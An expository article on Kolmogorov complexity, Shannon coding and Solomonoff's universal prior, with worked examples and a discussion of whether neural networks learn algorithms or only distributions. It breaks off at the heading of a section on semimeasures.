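# Solomonoff induction, shortest descriptions, and whether neural networks learn algorithms or distributions

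## Two ways to describe a source of data: by its frequencies and by its program

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of theoretical computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin published the idea independently in 1964, 1965 and 1966, respectively. Solomonoff wanted to use it for prediction. If a short program reproduces the observations so far, its further output is a reasonable guess at what comes next. In Claude Shannon's older information theory, published in 1948, the information in a message depends on how probable the message is.

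The two theories differ on what counts as finding the regularity in data, and this difference now matters for neural networks. A network that predicts a sequence well may have learned the procedure that generates it, or only its statistics. Stating this question precisely requires concepts from both theories.

### A million digits of pi and a million coin flips

The first million binary digits of pi after the point and a million tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads, both give strings that are about half zeros and half ones. Counting pairs or triples doesn't distinguish the two strings, and people can't tell them apart by eye. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper that fits small programming languages to the sequences people write when they try to be random, gives the first 40 binary digits of pi as an example of a string that looks random but is highly compressible.

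A predictor that works from frequencies alone will therefore give each next bit a probability of about 1/2 in both strings, and encoding either string with those probabilities takes about a million bits. But a short program can print the digits of pi, given only the number of digits. Almost certainly no such program exists for the coin flips. The process that produced them does have a short description: each bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. This describes a distribution, and doesn't determine any of the million outcomes.

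### Codes and probabilities

A code gives each possible message a string of bits, its codeword. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver who reads from left to right always knows where each one ends. Grünwald and Vitányi, in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2008), give the example of four messages with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The sequence of messages 1, 4, 2, 1 becomes 0111100, which can be split into codewords in only one way.

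Short codewords are scarce. Half of all infinite bit strings begin with 0, so whoever uses 0 as a codeword has spent half the supply, because no other codeword may begin with 0. A codeword of length $l$ spends a share $2^{-l}$. The shares cannot overlap, so they add up to at most 1:

$$\sum_x 2^{-l(x)} \le 1.$$

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies it belongs to some prefix-free code. Probabilities also sum to at most 1, which is why codes and probabilities are interchangeable. An outcome of probability $p$ can have a codeword of $-\log p$ bits, rounded up (logarithms here are to base 2), and a codeword of $l$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-l}$.

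To find the codewords, Shannon's construction orders the messages from most to least probable. For each message, it adds up the probabilities of all the messages before it, writes the sum in binary, and keeps the first $-\log p$ digits after the point, with $-\log p$ rounded up to a whole number. With probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the sums are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, which in binary are 0.0, 0.10, 0.110 and 0.111. The codewords are therefore 0, 10, 110 and 111, as in the example above.

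Their average length is 1.75 bits. That is also the Shannon entropy of the distribution,

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x),$$

and no prefix-free code has a smaller average. Someone who builds the code for a mistaken distribution $Q$ pays an extra $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ bits on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if $Q$ equals $P$. As Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, explain, a learner that estimates a source to within a small divergence has thereby found a nearly optimal code for it.

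Rounding codeword lengths up to whole bits wastes space when each symbol carries little information. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, yet no codeword is shorter than one bit. This limit applies to any code that encodes letters one at a time. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) gives the version of Shannon's theorem for such codes that starts from the letter counts of a single given word, with no random source. Arithmetic coding rounds only once because it gives the whole sequence one codeword, the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. A million tosses of the biased coin then take about 469,000 bits, with an overhead of at most 2 bits according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026).

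The same arithmetic applies to a predictor that reads a sequence symbol by symbol. Its probabilities for the symbols that actually came multiply to its probability for the whole sequence, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log P(x_1\dots x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log P(x_t \mid x_1\dots x_{t-1}).$$

Each term on the right is the predictor's log loss on one symbol, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that symbol. A predictor's regret relative to another is its total loss minus the other's. A predictor that always answers 1/2 loses exactly one bit per digit on both the pi string and the coin flips, which explains the million bits from before. A predictor that computes pi and gives probability 1 to each correct digit loses nothing on the pi string, but no predictor can have an expected loss below a million bits on the coin flips.

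The zero for pi leaves out the length of the predictor, which the receiver also needs to recover the string. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which scores language models by how well they compress text, uses the sum above and states that it excludes the storage of the model's parameters. Kolmogorov's measure includes the predictor because it counts the full length of the shortest program that outputs the string.

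### The shortest program

A program here is a finite string of bits that a machine reads. The machine may then print something and halt, or it may run forever. The machines are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A universal machine can run any program written for any other machine, given a fixed translator. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, build one by numbering all the machines $T_1, T_2, \dots$ and having the universal machine $U$ read a number $i$, followed by an input $y$, and then do whatever $T_i$ would do with $y$. They also require that no halting program be the beginning of another. The halting programs then form a prefix-free code, so everything said above about codes applies to them.

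The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt:

$$K(x) = \min\{\, l(z) : U(z) = x \,\}.$$

The program for the pi string consists of a fixed part, perhaps a few thousand bits in an ordinary programming language, plus an encoding of the number of digits wanted. The standard prefix-free code for whole numbers in Grünwald and Vitányi's chapter uses roughly $\log n + 2\log\log n + 1$ bits to encode $n$, or 28 bits for one million after rounding. Two million would take one more bit.

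**Invariance.** The definition mentions a particular machine, and another machine gives other lengths. The gap, however, has a bound that does not depend on $x$. Let $K_1$ measure program length in Lisp and $K_2$ in Java, and let $\Lambda$ be an interpreter for Java written in Lisp. If $p$ is the shortest Java program that prints $x$, then $\Lambda$ followed by $p$ is a Lisp program that prints $x$, so $K_1(x) \le K_2(x) + l(\Lambda)$. An interpreter in the other direction gives the opposite inequality. Together,

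$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C,$$

where $C$ is the length of the longer interpreter. There is a price. The theory can say how $K$ grows along longer and longer strings, but a bare statement that some one string has complexity 512 means little until somebody names the machine.

**Incompressibility.** There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but only $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{m-1} = 2^m - 1$ programs shorter than $m$ bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than $2^{n-k}$ strings of length $n$ can have a complexity below $n-k$, a share of less than $2^{-k}$. For the million coin flips, the chance that some program more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence can print it is below one in a million. A program can always contain the string verbatim and copy it out. The length of that program is $n$ bits plus a constant and a header that marks where the string stops (the same 28 bits again). Nearly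 all strings therefore have a complexity close to their length.

No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. Suppose one could. Then another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with $K(x) \ge m$, for a given number $m$. The length of this search program is a constant $c$ plus the bits that specify $m$, which for large $m$ is at most about $2\log m$. But the shortest program for the printed string has at least $m$ bits, so $m \le c + 2\log m$, which is false once $m$ is large. For example, if $c$ were 10,000 bits and $m$ one million, a program of 10,028 bits would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. The argument is related to the paradox about "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words", a description that itself has fewer than twenty words.

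We can still approach $K(x)$ from above by running all programs in parallel and keeping the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. The length of that program eventually reaches $K(x)$, but there is no general way to know when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print $x$. An ordinary compressor such as gzip also gives an upper bound, once the length of the decompressor is added, and Grünwald and Vitányi expect this bound to be good for many kinds of data. But it can also be very bad. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of the string formed by writing 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. A tiny program can generate this string by counting in binary, yet LZ78, a classic compressor that provably approaches the best possible rate on every source with stable statistics, does not compress it in the long run.

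### Distributions that have programs

Kolmogorov saw his measure as filling a gap left by probability. He wrote that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it is hard to see how they would apply to the information in a novel, which nobody drew from a known population of novels. Grünwald and Vitányi give a starker example. If a source sends all $n$-bit messages with equal probability, the optimal code uses $n$ bits for the message of $n$ zeros, while a program that outputs the same message needs only about $\log n$ bits.

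A distribution can also have a program, so the two kinds of description are not mutually exclusive. A measure over binary sequences gives each finite string $x$ the probability $\mu(x)$ that a sequence begins with $x$. The probabilities of the string's two one-bit continuations must sum to its own, $\mu(x) = \mu(x0) + \mu(x1)$, and the empty string has probability 1. The measure is computable if some program, given $x$ and a desired precision, outputs $\mu(x)$ to that precision. The length of the shortest such program is the complexity of the measure.

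The fair coin is one of the simplest computable measures, with a program that returns $2^{-l(x)}$ for each string $x$. Pi also defines a computable measure, which assigns probability 1 to every string that begins pi's expansion and 0 to every other string. So both strings in the example have a source with a short program. The sources differ in their entropy per digit, which is one bit for the coin and zero for pi.

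A theorem in Grünwald and Vitányi's chapter ties the two theories together. For every computable distribution $P$ over finite strings,

$$0 \le \sum_x P(x)K(x) - H(P) \le K(P) + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a constant that does not depend on $P$. On average, the shortest program is as long as the entropy, plus at most the cost of describing the distribution. The reason for the upper bound is simple: a program can contain a description of $P$, work out Shannon's code for it, and then read the codeword of $x$. (Descriptions in two parts like this, the model first and then the data, later became a method of statistics in their own right.) For $n$ tosses of a coin with a rational bias, the description of $P$ grows only like $\log n$ while the entropy grows like $n$, so the extra cost per toss goes to zero. A single code, the one that uses shortest programs, is thus almost as good in the long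 run as the code made to measure for any computable source. Solomonoff's universal prior turns this into a method of prediction.

Functions and distributions are also closely linked in ordinary statistics. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) calls learning a function and learning a distribution "two sides of the same coin", and gives the example of fitting a straight line to points. Fitting the line directly gives the same weights as fitting a bell curve around it, and as the bell curve narrows, the distribution turns into the function.

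### What "it learned the algorithm" can mean

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a neural network as a function built from many simple units. The architecture fixes the units and their connections, and adjustable numbers, called weights and biases, determine which function the network computes. Training changes these numbers step by step to lower the average error on a set of examples. When the task is to predict the next symbol, the network outputs a probability for every candidate, and training lowers the average log loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out that this is the same as shortening the encoded training data when an arithmetic coder uses the network's probabilities.

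A trained network, together with its weights, is a program that computes a distribution. Nobody disputes that every language model has learned some algorithm in this weak sense. The dispute is over whether networks learn algorithms in a stronger sense. Learning a distribution means matching the probabilities of outcomes in the kind of data seen in training, whereas learning an algorithm in the stronger sense means acquiring a procedure that computes the outcomes, and so also works on inputs unlike those seen in training. People who say a network has learned an algorithm mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

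One claim is that the network predicts as a program-based predictor would. Goldberg and colleagues define a task of this kind, called sequence extrapolation, in which an unknown program, which may toss coins, produces a sequence in blocks. The learner is given only a limit on the program's length and another on its running time. Given the blocks so far, it has to produce the next one with nearly the same probabilities as the program would. For every program within the limits, it has to do this for most positions in the sequence. The task tests only output probabilities. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a roughly similar comparison between language models and a mixture of programs. A perfect predictor would keep assigning probability 1/2 to each side of a fair coin and would become confident about the digits of pi, provided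 the time limit allowed for computing them. A learner with too little computing time may go on treating pseudo-random digits as random.

Other people mean that the network stays right on inputs unlike its training data. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard framework for learning from labelled examples, doesn't require this. It requires only that the learner, with high probability, find a rule that makes few mistakes on fresh inputs *from the same distribution*. A network trained on sums of five-digit numbers could meet that standard and still fail on sums of twenty-digit numbers. In the extreme case, a table that stores the first million digits of pi has zero log loss on those digits but gives no prediction for the next one.

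The remaining claim is that the network's internal steps carry out the procedure. Neither good predictions nor correct answers on new inputs establish this directly. Goldberg and colleagues note that a learner can reproduce a source's distribution without revealing how the source was originally implemented. Even when a program computes a function exactly, its outputs don't determine which method it used. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, one that repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger and one that takes remainders. For 48 and 18, the first uses five subtractions and the second uses three divisions, and both end at 6. Any program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, since repeated subtraction is a way of finding a remainder. But a program that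 implements the remainder version need not implement the subtraction version, because it may find remainders another way.

So a question such as "does the network run Euclid's algorithm?" has no answer until we specify how finely to describe the steps. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) studies which algorithm an individual trained network implements, given the values of its parameters. It starts with a network whose weights already encode a known algorithm and trains it further, which is easier than working out an algorithm from weights that began as random numbers.

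A network can also follow the steps of Euclid's algorithm internally and still fail on new inputs. A network with a fixed number of layers might carry out the remainder version, one division per layer. It would follow the algorithm exactly on pairs of numbers that need no more divisions than its layers allow, but it would fail a test on large inputs that need more.

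## Solomonoff's universal prior, 1960 to 1978

To use Bayes' rule, a predictor starts with a prior probability for every hypothesis. It multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. The rule does not specify the priors. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes the common Bayesian view that a prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify in any absolute sense, and that no prior suits all circumstances. In a 1960 report for the Zator Company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Solomonoff proposed deriving a prior from the lengths of computer programs.

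Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, set out four models of prediction. In one of them, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. He gave few rigorous results and wasn't certain that the first model was equivalent to the other three. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff reports that by 1967 he had found all four to be effectively equivalent, at varying levels of rigour. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, his work apparently got little attention until Kolmogorov began to refer to it in 1968. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin then gave the theory exact definitions in 1970 and 1971.

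### Random bits into a machine

In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff describes a machine with three tapes. It reads its input tape and writes its output tape in one direction only, and uses the third tape for intermediate work. It cannot revise a symbol it has printed, so further input can only extend the output. Such a machine is called monotone. Unlike the machine in the definition of $K(x)$, it doesn't have to halt and may print forever.

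The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal monotone machine prints output that begins with $x$ when a fair coin toss decides each input bit.

To write this as a sum, call a finite input $p$ a description of $x$ if the machine prints something beginning with $x$ after reading no more than $p$. The description is minimal if it stops being one when we remove its last bit. Random input begins with a given $p$ with probability $2^{-l(p)}$. No minimal description of $x$ is the beginning of another, so the random input can begin with at most one of them, and their probabilities add:

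$$M(x) = \sum_{p\ \text{minimal for}\ x} 2^{-l(p)}.$$

A toy machine, far from universal, shows how the sum works. If its input begins with 1, it copies every later input bit to the output. If the input begins with 00, it prints zeros forever. If the input begins with 01, it prints a single 1 and then computes forever without printing anything else. The minimal descriptions of the string 0 are 00 and 10, each with probability 1/4, so the machine's output begins with 0 with probability 1/2. The inputs 000 and 001 also produce a 0, but 00 already accounts for their combined probability of 1/4. Counting non-minimal descriptions as well would add that 1/4 again at each longer length and make the sum infinite.

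For a string of ten zeros, the minimal descriptions are 00 and the 11-bit input consisting of a 1 and ten zeros. A minimal description therefore need not be the shortest, as Chedid (2026) also stresses in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*. The probabilities of the two descriptions add up to 1/4 + 1/2048. For eleven zeros, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4096.

Prediction is a division. The probability that the next bit is 1, given that the output so far begins with $x$, is

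$$M(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)},$$

and likewise for 0. With the toy machine in place of the universal one, the probability of another zero after ten zeros is 1025/1026. After a single zero it is only 3/4, because the copying program still accounts for half of the total.

### Programs that fall silent

After a single 1, the toy machine behaves differently. The only minimal description of 10 is 110, and the only one of 11 is 111, so each string has probability 1/8. Together they have probability 1/4, while the string 1 has probability 1/2. The remaining 1/4 comes from the input 01, which prints only a 1.

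The same happens with a universal machine. Some programs print $x$ and then halt, and others keep running without ever printing another symbol. Hence

$$M(x0) + M(x1) \le M(x),$$

where a proper probability measure would have an equals sign. A function that satisfies this inequality, and gives the empty string at most 1, is a semimeasure.

No general procedure can remove the silent programs, because none can determine which programs will print again. For the same reason, no program can compute $M(x)$ exactly. We can only approach it from below, with the same kind of parallel search that approaches $K(x)$ from above. Each time the search finds a new minimal description $p$ of $x$, we add $2^{-l(p)}$ to a running total. The total never falls, and it tends to $M(x)$. Functions that a program can approach from below in this way are called lower-semicomputable.

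Levin's framework allows probability to be lost when a machine stops producing output. When random bits drive a monotone machine, the output probabilities always form a lower-semicomputable semimeasure, and every lower-semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine. A program can therefore list all these semimeasures by listing the instructions of all monotone machines. No program can list only the computable measures, because it would have to recognise which machines never stop producing output. According to Sterkenburg, semimeasures are mainly a formal necessity that allows the class to have a universal member.

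### The same prior as a mixture

A universal monotone machine can work by reading a codeword for the number $i$, then running the $i$-th monotone machine on the rest of the input. If the codewords form a prefix-free code, random input selects machine $i$ with probability $w_i = 2^{-l}$, where $l$ is the length of its codeword. The selected machine then prints something beginning with $x$ with probability $\nu_i(x)$, where $\nu_i$ is its semimeasure. Adding up the possibilities gives

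$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(x).$$

A sum over programs that print $x$ is also a weighted average over sources that might have produced $x$. The toy machine gives a weight of 1/2 to the fair coin (the copying program), 1/4 to the source of endless zeros, and 1/4 to the source that prints a 1 and then prints nothing more.

In this form, each description consists of a codeword for the source, followed by the bits the source needs to produce this particular $x$. There are a million of these further bits for the million coin flips and none for pi. The program for pi also no longer has to include the number of digits, since a monotone machine can go on printing.

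We write $K(\mu)$ for the length of the shortest codeword that makes the universal machine imitate a computable measure $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ differs from the length of the shortest program that calculates $\mu$'s probabilities by at most a constant. The weight of $\mu$ in the mixture is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

One can define a universal prior by running a universal machine on random bits or by mixing all lower-semicomputable semimeasures with suitable positive weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, reports a proof by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that the two definitions yield the same class of priors.

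Young extends the result to data made up of many separate texts instead of one long sequence, which is closer to machine learning. Joining the texts end to end would add possibly meaningless information about their order, so Young instead puts a prior over universal machines, each with its own version of $M$, and updates it on the whole collection. This still yields the same class of priors as Solomonoff's method, because a mixture of universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture.

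### Dominance and the regret bound

Every term in the mixture is at least zero, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

$$M(x) \ge w_i\, \nu_i(x).$$

This property, called dominance, means that $M$ gives any sequence $x$ at least a fraction $w_i$ of the probability that member $i$ of the mixture gives it. The fraction doesn't depend on $x$ or its length.

Taking logarithms on both sides turns this into a bound on the regret of $M$ relative to $\nu_i$:

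$$-\log M(x) - \bigl(-\log \nu_i(x)\bigr) \le -\log w_i.$$

For a computable measure $\mu$, the right-hand side is at most $K(\mu)$ bits.

Suppose, for example, that 100 bits are enough to describe the coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Then the expected total loss of $M$ is at most 100 bits more than that of someone who knows the coin's bias, whether the coin is tossed a million times or a billion.

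If the source for pi has a codeword of 3,000 bits, $M$ loses at most 3,000 bits over the whole infinite expansion, because the source gives every correct digit probability 1 and loses nothing. Each time $M$ gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 3,000 times.

The regret bound holds for every sequence, even one that no program generates. Sterkenburg uses this to reinterpret the mixture as a pool of predictors. After each symbol, every predictor's weight is multiplied by the probability that predictor assigned to the symbol, and the weights are rescaled. The pool predicts nearly as well as its best member. If every member predicts badly, the bound still holds, but the pool may predict badly too.

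The proof also works for any other mixture with positive weights. Program lengths affect only the size of the constant, which is small for sources that the chosen machine can describe briefly. A different universal machine gives different constants.

### The convergence theorem of 1978

A small regret in total log loss suggests that the predictions are close to the true probabilities. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem makes this precise for data from a computable measure $\mu$.

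Start with the expected regret of $M$ relative to $\mu$ over the first $n$ bits. The regret is a sum over steps. At each step, its expected value given the past is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_t$ between the true probabilities for the next bit and those of $M$. The regret bound therefore gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,[D_t] \le K(\mu)\ \text{bits} = K(\mu)\ln 2\ \text{nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that comes from natural logarithms.

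The divergence also limits the error in the probabilities. Let $a$ be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and $b$ the probability that $M$ gives it. In nats,

$$2(a-b)^2 \le D_t.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, for instance, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is about 0.37 if no probability is lost. We can prove the inequality in that case by holding $a$ fixed and moving $b$ away from it. Both sides are zero when $b = a$. The derivative of the right side minus the left is $(b-a)\left(\frac{1}{b(1-b)} - 4\right)$, and since $b(1-b)$ is never more than 1/4, the difference grows as $b$ moves away from $a$ in either direction. If $M$ loses some probability to silent programs, the divergence is even larger, so the inequality still holds.

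Putting the two steps together and letting $n$ go to infinity,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(\mu(1 \mid x_{<t}) - M(1 \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$. The factor in front of $K(\mu)$ is about 0.35.

For a source with a 100-bit description, the expected squared errors add up to at most 34.7 over an infinite sequence. A probability that is off by more than 0.1 has a squared error above 0.01, so the expected number of such steps is at most 34.7/0.01, or about 3,470. For probabilities off by more than 0.01, the limit is 34.7/0.0001, or about 347,000 steps.

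The theorem doesn't determine when the errors occur. Consider a source that prints a million zeros and then ones forever. Its description is short because the number one million takes only 28 bits in the code for whole numbers used earlier. But after a million zeros, $M$ gives another zero a probability close to 1, so it makes a large error at the change. Solomonoff concludes from the finite total that the squared error must shrink faster than $1/n$, because the sum of $1/n$ is infinite. But a finite total rules out only squared errors that stay above some fixed multiple of $1/n$. Squared errors well above $1/n$ can still occur at increasingly rare steps.

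A specialised method can also have a much smaller total of expected squared errors for a very long time. Laplace's rule estimates a coin's probability of heads as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the rule's total is about 1.5 over the first million tosses. This total grows without limit, unlike the total for $M$, but it takes roughly $10^{166}$ tosses to reach 34.7, which is an upper bound on the total for $M$. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that one predictor has a finite total for *every* computable source, whereas Laplace's rule would keep giving probabilities near one half for a sequence that alternates between heads and tails.

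The probability lost to silent programs is also bounded. If $M$ gives probability $u$ to there being no next symbol, this adds at least $-\ln(1-u)$ nats to the expected loss, which is at least $u$. The expected sum of the lost probabilities is therefore at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, or about 69 for the 100-bit source. Solomonoff published this bound in 2008. Rescaling the two predictions at each step so that they sum to 1 raises both probabilities, so it can only reduce the loss.

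Since the expected total is finite, the actual total is finite with probability 1, and so the error goes to zero with probability 1. There may still be exceptional sequences on which it does not. A stronger result would be convergence on every Martin-Löf random sequence, meaning every sequence that passes all effective statistical tests for $\mu$. *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* presents a lower-semicomputable semimeasure that converges on all of these sequences, though it is not universal.

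### How much the shortest program contributes

The bounds depend on the length of the source's shortest description, but $M$ adds up contributions from all descriptions. How much of the total comes from the shortest one?

The answer is cleanest for programs that print exactly $x$ and halt, the kind that defines $K(x)$. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that random input makes the universal prefix-free machine print $x$ and halt. It is the sum of $2^{-l(p)}$ over all programs $p$ for $x$. The shortest program alone contributes $2^{-K(x)}$, so $K(x)$ is at least $-\log m(x)$. Levin's coding theorem of 1974 gives the other direction:

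$$-\log m(x) \le K(x) \le -\log m(x) + c,$$

with the same constant $c$ for all strings. A string that many long programs print must also have a short program.

The proof constructs one with a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of probability for each string. Whenever the total for $x$ first exceeds a threshold $2^{-k}$, the procedure reserves a codeword of $k+1$ bits for $x$. If $m(x)$ is 0.3, the total eventually exceeds 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and $x$ gets codewords of 3, 4, 5 and more bits. These use 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4 of the code space, which is less than 0.3. In general, the codewords for $x$ use less than $m(x)$. The values of $m$ over all strings sum to at most 1, so by the Kraft inequality there is room for every codeword, though the codewords must be assigned in a careful order because the requests arrive one at a time. A decoder can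 repeat the whole process to find the string for a given codeword. The shortest codeword for $x$ has at most $-\log m(x) + 2$ bits, and $c$ covers the 2 extra bits and the length of the decoder.

The shortest program therefore has at least the fraction $2^{-c}$ of the total weight for $x$, but not necessarily a majority. If $c$ were 20, the guaranteed fraction would be about one in a million. But the sum converges for every $x$, so the programs up to some finite length have 99% of the weight.

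The coding theorem doesn't carry over fully to $M$. The shortest description of $x$ on the universal monotone machine has length $Km(x)$, which is at least $-\log M(x)$, but Sterkenburg points out that the gap between the two isn't bounded by a constant. The gap can't grow fast, because the theorem applies once a program also specifies where $x$ stops. For a million digits, specifying this takes 28 bits plus a constant.

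Predicting from shortest lengths also has a more practical problem. Replacing $M(x)$ by $2^{-Km(x)}$ and dividing as before gives only probabilities that are powers of two, such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4, because description lengths are whole numbers. These probabilities can never converge to 0.9 for the biased coin. Even if the error in the *total* description length is bounded, every prediction can have a large error, since a prediction depends on the difference between two lengths. $M$ can approach 0.9 because it sums over all programs.

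### Averaging over programs and choosing one

Solomonoff induction predicts by averaging over every program that fits the data, rather than by using only the shortest. This averaging ensures that $M$ loses at most $K(\mu)$ bits more than a predictor that had the shortest description of the source from the start, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of that description.

A mixture of four programs with invented lengths shows the difference. The remaining prior weight goes to programs that print nothing. Suppose the data are 01010101.

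| Program | Length in bits | Prior weight | Probability of the data | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros forever | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fair coin | 3 | 1/8 | 1/256 | 1/2048 | 1.4% |
| 01 forever | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 64/2048 | 92.8% |
| 01 four times, then ones forever | 9 | 1/512 | 1 | 4/2048 | 5.8% |

The shortest program contradicts the data, so it drops out. The fair coin is also short, but its product halves with every digit. The products sum to 69/2048. The alternating program gives probability 1 to the next digit being 0, the fair coin gives it 1/2, and the program that switches to ones gives it probability 0. The mixture's probability that the next digit is 0 is therefore $(64 + 0.5)/69$, or 93.5%.

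Someone who keeps only the program with the shortest total description of model and data predicts 0 with certainty. If a 1 comes instead, that person's log loss is infinite, while the mixture loses about 3.9 bits. The 1 rules out the alternating program, leaving the program that switches to ones with a posterior of 8/9 and the fair coin with 1/9. Over all nine digits, the mixture has lost 8.83 bits, within the 9 bits the regret bound allows relative to the nine-bit program.

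The contrast is sharper early on. After the digits 01, the fair coin has a product of $1/8 \times 1/4 = 1/32$, and the alternating program also has 1/32. The probability that the next digit is 0 is 1/2 if we choose the coin, 1 if we choose the alternating program, and 25/33, or about 76%, if we use the mixture.

Solomonoff makes the same comparison with minimum description length and minimum message length, two statistical methods that keep only the best model. These methods predict about as well as the weighted average when one model has far more weight than the rest, but they rely too heavily on the best model when several have similar weights. He thought discarding models usually did little harm for a single kind of prediction. He favored keeping many mainly because problems change. A model that did best on past problems may fail on a new one, and scientists often build new theories from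 parts of old ones that failed.

Averaging also allows the predictions to converge without identifying any single program. If the table included a seven-bit program that also printed 01 forever by a different method, its prior weight would be a quarter of the five-bit program's. Both programs print the same sequence, so the odds between them would stay at four to one however much data arrived. For a deterministic source, the weight shifts to the programs that continue the sequence correctly and stays spread over all of them.

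Even sources with different probabilities can remain indistinguishable. Suppose one coin is fair and another has probability $1/2 + 2^{-(t+1)}$ of landing heads at toss $t$, which starts at 3/4 and quickly approaches 1/2. If the fair coin produces the data, infinitely many tosses provide on average only about 0.27 bits of evidence against the other coin. The posterior never settles on one of them, but after twenty tosses their predictions differ by less than one millionth.

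## What the universal prior cannot do: computability, choice of machine and Occam's razor, 1963 to now

Solomonoff's prior $M$ approaches the true probabilities for every computable source, but no program can calculate it. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper on inference appeared, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no computable predictor can have this guarantee. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a definition as the design for a learning machine, which he required to make computable predictions and eventually detect every computable pattern.

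### Putnam's diagonal argument

Suppose a program takes any string of past bits and returns the probability that the next bit is 1. We can build a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far (at the start there are none).
2. If it gives 1 a probability above 1/2, write down 0. Otherwise, write down 1.
3. Add the new bit to the past and go back to step 1.

The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its predictions never converge to the actual bits. Yet the sequence is computable, because the three steps are a program that generates it.

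Laplace's rule, used earlier to estimate a coin's bias, starts by giving the next bit a 1/2 probability of being 1, so we write 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, so we write 0. That brings it back to 1/2, and we write 1 again. Continuing this way produces 101010…, and the rule's estimates stay near 1/2 forever.

A predictor that also checks for alternation gets this sequence right, but the same three steps produce another one on which it fails. The program for the new sequence is only a few instructions longer than the predictor itself. After $t$ bits the predictor has lost at least $t$ bits, while a predictor that runs the program for the sequence loses nothing, so the regret grows without limit. (There is a small gap here. A computable probability may be exactly 1/2, and a program that only approximates it might never confirm this. It is enough to calculate the probability to within 0.01 and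 write down the bit that looks less likely, whose true probability is then at most 0.51.)

Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam's original condition was weaker than full computability. It required only that we can compute how many more confirming cases it would take to push the probability of the next one above 1/2. Even this weaker condition lets us construct a computable sequence that the predictor keeps getting wrong. We let a run of ones continue for the computed number of steps, write a 0 just when the predictor favours another 1, and then start a new run.

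Putnam's example of a pattern that any good method should detect was a law under which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and that he himself would consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Solomonoff can't give this answer, because his method is meant to learn every computable pattern, including this one.

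Putnam thought scientists already had a method that met both of his conditions. They predict with the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data, so they eventually settle on the true one if anyone proposes it. But no program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so the method is computable only if we don't count proposing hypotheses as part of it. Sterkenburg points out that a Bayesian mixture given the same hypotheses would do just as well. Putnam's argument therefore applies to every fixed method of prediction and gives no special reason to reject probabilities.

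### Semimeasures as a way out

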